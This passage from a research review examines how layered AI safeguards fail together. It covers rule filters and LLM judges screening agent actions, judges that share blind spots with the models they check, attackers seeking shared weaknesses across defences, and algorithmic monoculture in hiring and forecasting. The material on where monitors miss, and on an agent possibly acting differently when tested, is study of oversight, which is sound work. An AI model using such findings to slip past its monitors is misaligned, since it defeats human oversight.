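where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or −2.96/−2.25, which is about 1.3. Two independent judges would score 2, and two that missed exactly the same cases would score 1. (When the separate miss rates differ, complete overlap gives a little more than 1, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result.) The rules and Opus score 2.06.

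The other pairs follow the same pattern. Pairs of the four judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and pairs combining the rules with one judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. Yang also added a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, and tested it on 431 of the dangerous actions. This helped little, as its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.43.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. When actions sent to a human reviewer were counted as misses, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But these rules caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges. The original rules had added much more. On the same count, all four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, and adding the rule layer reduced this to two.

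Judges differ in how often they ask for human review, so their miss rates depend on whether a request for review counts as catching the action. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the dangerous actions, and the other judges on between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a reviewer would catch all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the choice of count, including how much a fourth judge adds to the other three. The gap between judge pairs and rule-and-judge pairs appeared under both counts, and again when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions.

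The result for rules and judges is weaker than it looks because it rests on very few joint misses, seven in the case of the rules and Opus. Yang set a test for independence in advance, using the odds ratio, which measures how much a miss by the rules changes the odds of a miss by the judge. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. To pass, a pair's 90% interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. The rules and Opus failed, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.79, and no other pair passed. The data are compatible with independence but do not establish it.

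The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions in a domain they were not written for, which included cloud accounts and software supply chains, compared with about 6% in the other two collections. Even if a layer fails independently of the others, it can at best halve the number of dangerous actions that get through if it misses half of them.

All three collections came from the project that produced the rules. When Yang tried 558 risky command-line scripts from another team, every safeguard missed most of them, and the rule-and-judge pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. Judge pairs were still closer to complete overlap. I would therefore expect a rule to complement a judge better than a second judge does, but I would not expect the pair's miss rate on new material to equal the product of the rule's and the judge's miss rates.

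The actions were also written in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards. The experiment therefore cannot show how the layers perform against a determined attacker or when the agent behaves differently under test.

### Three meanings of failing together

Yang could not determine why the judges failed together. Hard cases explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how difficulty was scored and misses were counted. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran into the same problem with seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. They argue that researchers have confused three quantities.

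Tests of layered safeguards can measure three different things. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when an attacker can reword them for each one. The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same wording, which is what the joint-probability formula describes. The third is how often an attacker gets past the complete stack. The results can differ greatly. For example, an attacker might be able to beat each of two safeguards on every request, but only with wordings that the other would catch, so no single wording beats both. Measuring safeguards separately also misses the effect of one layer on the next, for instance when one changes the text that another reads.

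For the first of these quantities, the average phi between safeguards was 0.585, excluding pairs with one safeguard that almost never failed. Some requests succeeded more easily than others even with no safeguard in place, and this difference in difficulty explained 71% of the association. Allowing for it reduced phi to 0.171. Two runs against the unprotected model had a phi of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a distinguishably higher one. A high correlation between two safeguards is therefore weak evidence of a common flaw unless researchers also measure the model without them.

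Stacking also made the chatbot less useful. Without safeguards, it refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Overlap between the safeguards had kept the separate total at 60, rather than the 81 expected if they refused harmless requests independently, but interactions between the layers cancelled that benefit.

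The percentages may not carry over to current systems. Both chatbots in the study were open models from 2023 with seven billion parameters, very small by today's standards. For the second chatbot, which refused far more readily, difficulty explained only 34% of the association. The method also works worst on the most effective safeguards, because they produce few or no failures to correlate.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

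A judge can also share blind spots with the model whose work it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured how alike two models were from a multiple-choice version of the same questions, using

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

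Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would choose the same option. The measure is therefore 0 for unrelated models and rises as two models make more of the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for it, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

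In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model also gained more when its supervisor made different mistakes from its own. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They found little sign that harder questions explained this trend. However, the evidence is correlational, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests, which are very different from reviewing an agent's actions.

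Ghanem proposes checking for this kind of dependence directly by dividing the judge's miss rate on a model's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws someone else planted. If a judge misses 20% of planted flaws and 40% of the model's own, the ratio is 2, and assuming independence would predict only half as many escaped flaws as actually occur.

### Attackers who look for shared weaknesses

A sceptic could object that such averages are irrelevant to security, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one input in a million defeats every layer, the attacker will look for that input and use it repeatedly.

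Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answered a similar objection about computer networks. As Alotaibi and Ahmed summarise their account, the adversary is the common cause. Attacks are deliberate, but probability still applies because the defender does not know which attack will come next or whether it will work. How far one attacker can defeat several defences also depends on what the defences share. Guessing a separate password for each of thirteen servers takes thirteen times as much work as guessing one. But if all thirteen run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the rest with little extra effort.

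Littlewood and Strigini use the Littlewood–Miller formula with attacks in place of inputs. The formula's average miss rates depend on the mix of attacks, which the attacker controls, so they recommend measuring each defence separately against each type of attack. For example, suppose that failures are independent within each type.

| Type of attack | Share of test cases | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
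|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Across the whole test, each defence misses 26% of attacks and both miss about 1%, far below the 6.8% expected if they failed independently. Phi is about −0.30, which suggests an excellent pair. But an attacker who uses only type 3 attacks still succeeds a quarter of the time. The objection is therefore right about the overall average, but it makes shared weaknesses more important, because attackers will look for them. The breakdown by type shows the defender where a third layer is needed.

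This approach requires knowing the types of attack in advance. Littlewood and Strigini think past data may help predict vandalism by large crowds, but that extrapolating to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that reliability models assume a fixed distribution of inputs, but an attacker can change it after seeing what the defences share. They advise researchers to report which adversary they tested against, and to treat results from a weak adversary as an upper limit on how diverse the safeguards are.

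## When many decision-makers rely on similar models

Someone turned down by one bank can apply to another. The second bank acts as a backup for the applicant, although nobody designed it as one, but it helps little if both banks use the same scoring model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens the term to include similar algorithms, such as ones trained on the same data or built from the same model. Few industries rely on a single program, but some rely heavily on a few vendors. At the time of the 2022 paper, about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, used the hiring vendor HireVue.

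They were concerned with systemic failure, in which one person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure of outcome homogenization is

(observed rate of systemic failure) / (product of the separate failure rates)

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject 0.8%. If all three in fact reject 8%, the measure is 10. A value of 1 matches independence, and anything higher means that the same people are failing repeatedly. Engineers make the same comparison when they ask whether redundant safeguards fail together. For two decision-makers with the same failure rate p, the measure is another way of writing the failure correlation, phi:

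1 + phi·(1−p)/p

As with safeguards, the same phi therefore gives a much higher value when failures are rare.

### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested the component-sharing hypothesis, that decision-makers who share components will fail the same people more often. In one set of experiments, simple models used credit records or US census data to make predictions, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models either all trained on the same people's records or each trained on a separate random sample from the same source. Sharing records generally increased this homogenization, although there were exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the effect.

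In the census data, the effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, where the measure stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only racial groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

Experiments on sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. For photographs of celebrities, Bommasani and colleagues trained some models from scratch and built others on CLIP, a foundation model for images. Contrary to the hypothesis, the models trained from scratch were more homogeneous. They suspect that these models all learned the quirks of one narrow collection of photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training data protected the others from this. In the text experiments, the most homogeneous models were those built by leaving the foundation model unchanged and training only a final classifier, as predicted. But keeping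 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogeneity as adjusting all of them.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically why failures caused by shared training data can be hard to fix. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is qualified in an unusual way, and five firms train on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include no such applicant, in which case all five models may reject applicants of this kind. Retraining on the same records doesn't help, because they contain no evidence about these applicants. If each firm had its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets would lack such an applicant is 0.7%. Pooling the 5,000 records and sharing them would give the same 0.7%. Retraining can help when a failure comes from randomness in the training process, since another run may get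 the case right.

### Systems from different companies

Buying systems from different companies does not make their failures independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on eleven datasets of speech, text and faces. Three systems processed each dataset, and in all eleven they failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, and its last column is the ratio of the published rates.

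| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment of text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

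In both DIGIT and WAIMAI, the other two systems also failed on about 59% of the cases where the best system failed. The measure is more than four times higher for WAIMAI only because its systems failed less often. The 59% figure would be more informative than the measure to a user whom the best system has just failed.

Improving one system did little to help the people whom all three had failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its improvement came on cases that both other systems had got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

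Large language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a four-option question, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

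Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. These figures also don't show how often two models are wrong together, the rate that matters for systemic failure.

### Exclusion in hiring

Kim and colleagues measured something closer to systemic failure in a simulated job market. Twenty language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. When the 20 firms used a mixture of models, about 20% got none. This was much lower than with a single model, but still far above the rate for random rankings. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

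Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked whether this agreement comes from a model's initial training on text or from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and give better answers. They tested ten open models from ten providers, before and after post-training, by having them choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, with details drawn from real labour-market data. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and repeated every comparison 20 times. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

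The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Ten independent models that each rejected half the applicants would exclude about 1%. Most of the rise came from greater agreement about qualifications. With demographic differences averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38 on average, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.09.

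The 17.3% is hard to interpret as a harm. In a contest between two people, ten perfect judges would all reject the weaker one, and the exclusion rate would be 50%. A rise in exclusion can therefore mean the models have become better at the task.

The results for age are more troubling, as eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. Across eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards. The gap between the most and least excluded groups widened in percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from nearly three to below two. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and read short structured profiles instead of full résumés.

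### Errors in forecasting

People who combine forecasts rely on errors cancelling out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether this happens with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

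However, this definition can produce a correlation even when nobody has made a mistake, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. If three forecasters each give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss and the correlation is 1. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those values come from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

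Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than its movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it provides little evidence for or against such an effect. The crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, and less expert users might defer to the models more.

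### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is mistaken where the number of places is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that defined monoculture.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, in turn. If the firms share a ranking, C gets no job in two of the six possible orders, the ones that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, C gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. When nothing is known about the rankings, C's risk is therefore one in three either way. Under a shared ranking, the first firm's runner-up gets the second job, so one rejection does not lead to another. With many firms and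 separate rankings, even a candidate whom every firm ranks second can miss out if each firm has a different favourite.

This is a strong objection to exclusion figures from simulations that don't give firms posts to fill. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they had 60 applicants compete for jobs at 30 firms with one post each. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job under a single model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

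Even when the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm can affect who gets them. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each choose between their own evaluator and a more accurate algorithm available to both. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent ranking would add new information about the remaining candidates.

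The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss for one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could combine all the firms' assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm led to the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But they doubt that collecting every firm's assessments would be practical.

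In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) object to monoculture for a different reason, which is that they want people to have several routes to success. In their view, a single assessment that controls most of those routes is a severe bottleneck even if it is otherwise justified. Someone whose talents the assessment cannot detect has few other routes. Hedden and Raghavan's equal odds do not help this person, because the odds are equal only while nobody knows whom the algorithm undervalues. Once that is known, replacing the algorithm would give this person the job and take it from someone else, so the case for replacing it depends on who should bear the loss and for how long. The total number of unemployed people would not show whether a shared algorithm kept the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond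 to new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same people. They offer models to support this but no employment data.

### Harms without a quota

The objection from fixed jobs doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, because one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's. Suppose 1,000 people with a disease each visit three clinics, and each clinic uses a system that misses 10% of cases. If the systems fail independently, all three will miss about one of the 1,000 people. If the clinics share one system, all three will miss the same 100. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the objection doesn't apply to film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

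They expect competition to limit the problem even for awards, because a second ceremony with the same winners would have no audience. A hospital has no such reason to differ from its rivals. Language models may also be poor at differing when they have a reason to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for choosing differently from a partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies of the same model.

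A shared diagnostic system could still be the better choice if it is much more accurate. If it missed 1% of cases, ten of the 1,000 patients would go undiagnosed however many clinics they visited. With three independent systems that each miss 10%, one patient would go undiagnosed if everyone visited all three clinics, but 100 would if everyone visited just one. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many patients seek another opinion.

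The effect of relying on similar models also depends on what they replace. Toups and colleagues compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images. Within each group, members tended to be right or wrong on the same images, and this was more pronounced among the doctors. Replacing several doctors with several models would therefore not necessarily increase the number of patients whom all of them misdiagnose. But the models' outcomes, unlike the doctors', were more homogeneous on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin.

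### The choice of baseline

All these comparisons need a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the result. The paper re-examines data from the study of correlated errors by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also co-wrote. It adds question difficulty to the baseline, using a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method assumes that a correct answer is more likely when the model is abler or the question is easier, and that models otherwise succeed or fail independently. This assumption is close to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separately written programs fail together. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations between models and turned some of them slightly negative. The same happened when the method was compared with the similarity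 measure that Goel and colleagues used for LLM judges.

But a question is hard or easy only relative to the models that attempt it. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared uncorrelated, because the method rated a question as hard if they all failed it. The correlation reappeared when the analysis included other companies' models, some of which answered such questions correctly. The method is therefore most likely to miss monoculture when all the models in the data are alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

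Toups and colleagues had left difficulty out for a related reason: what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. They easily labelled sample photographs of faces that all three commercial systems had got wrong. Leaving difficulty out makes sense for counting the people every system fails, since a patient is no better off if the case was difficult. A hospital choosing a second system also needs to know why systems fail on the same cases. Another vendor's system may help if the failures come from shared components, but probably won't if the cases are hard for every system on the market.

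Jo and colleagues recommend testing several defensible baselines on a varied set of models and explaining any disagreement between the baselines. For the HELM models, they could not tell whether difficulty or monoculture was responsible. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than their subject strengths, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among these models.
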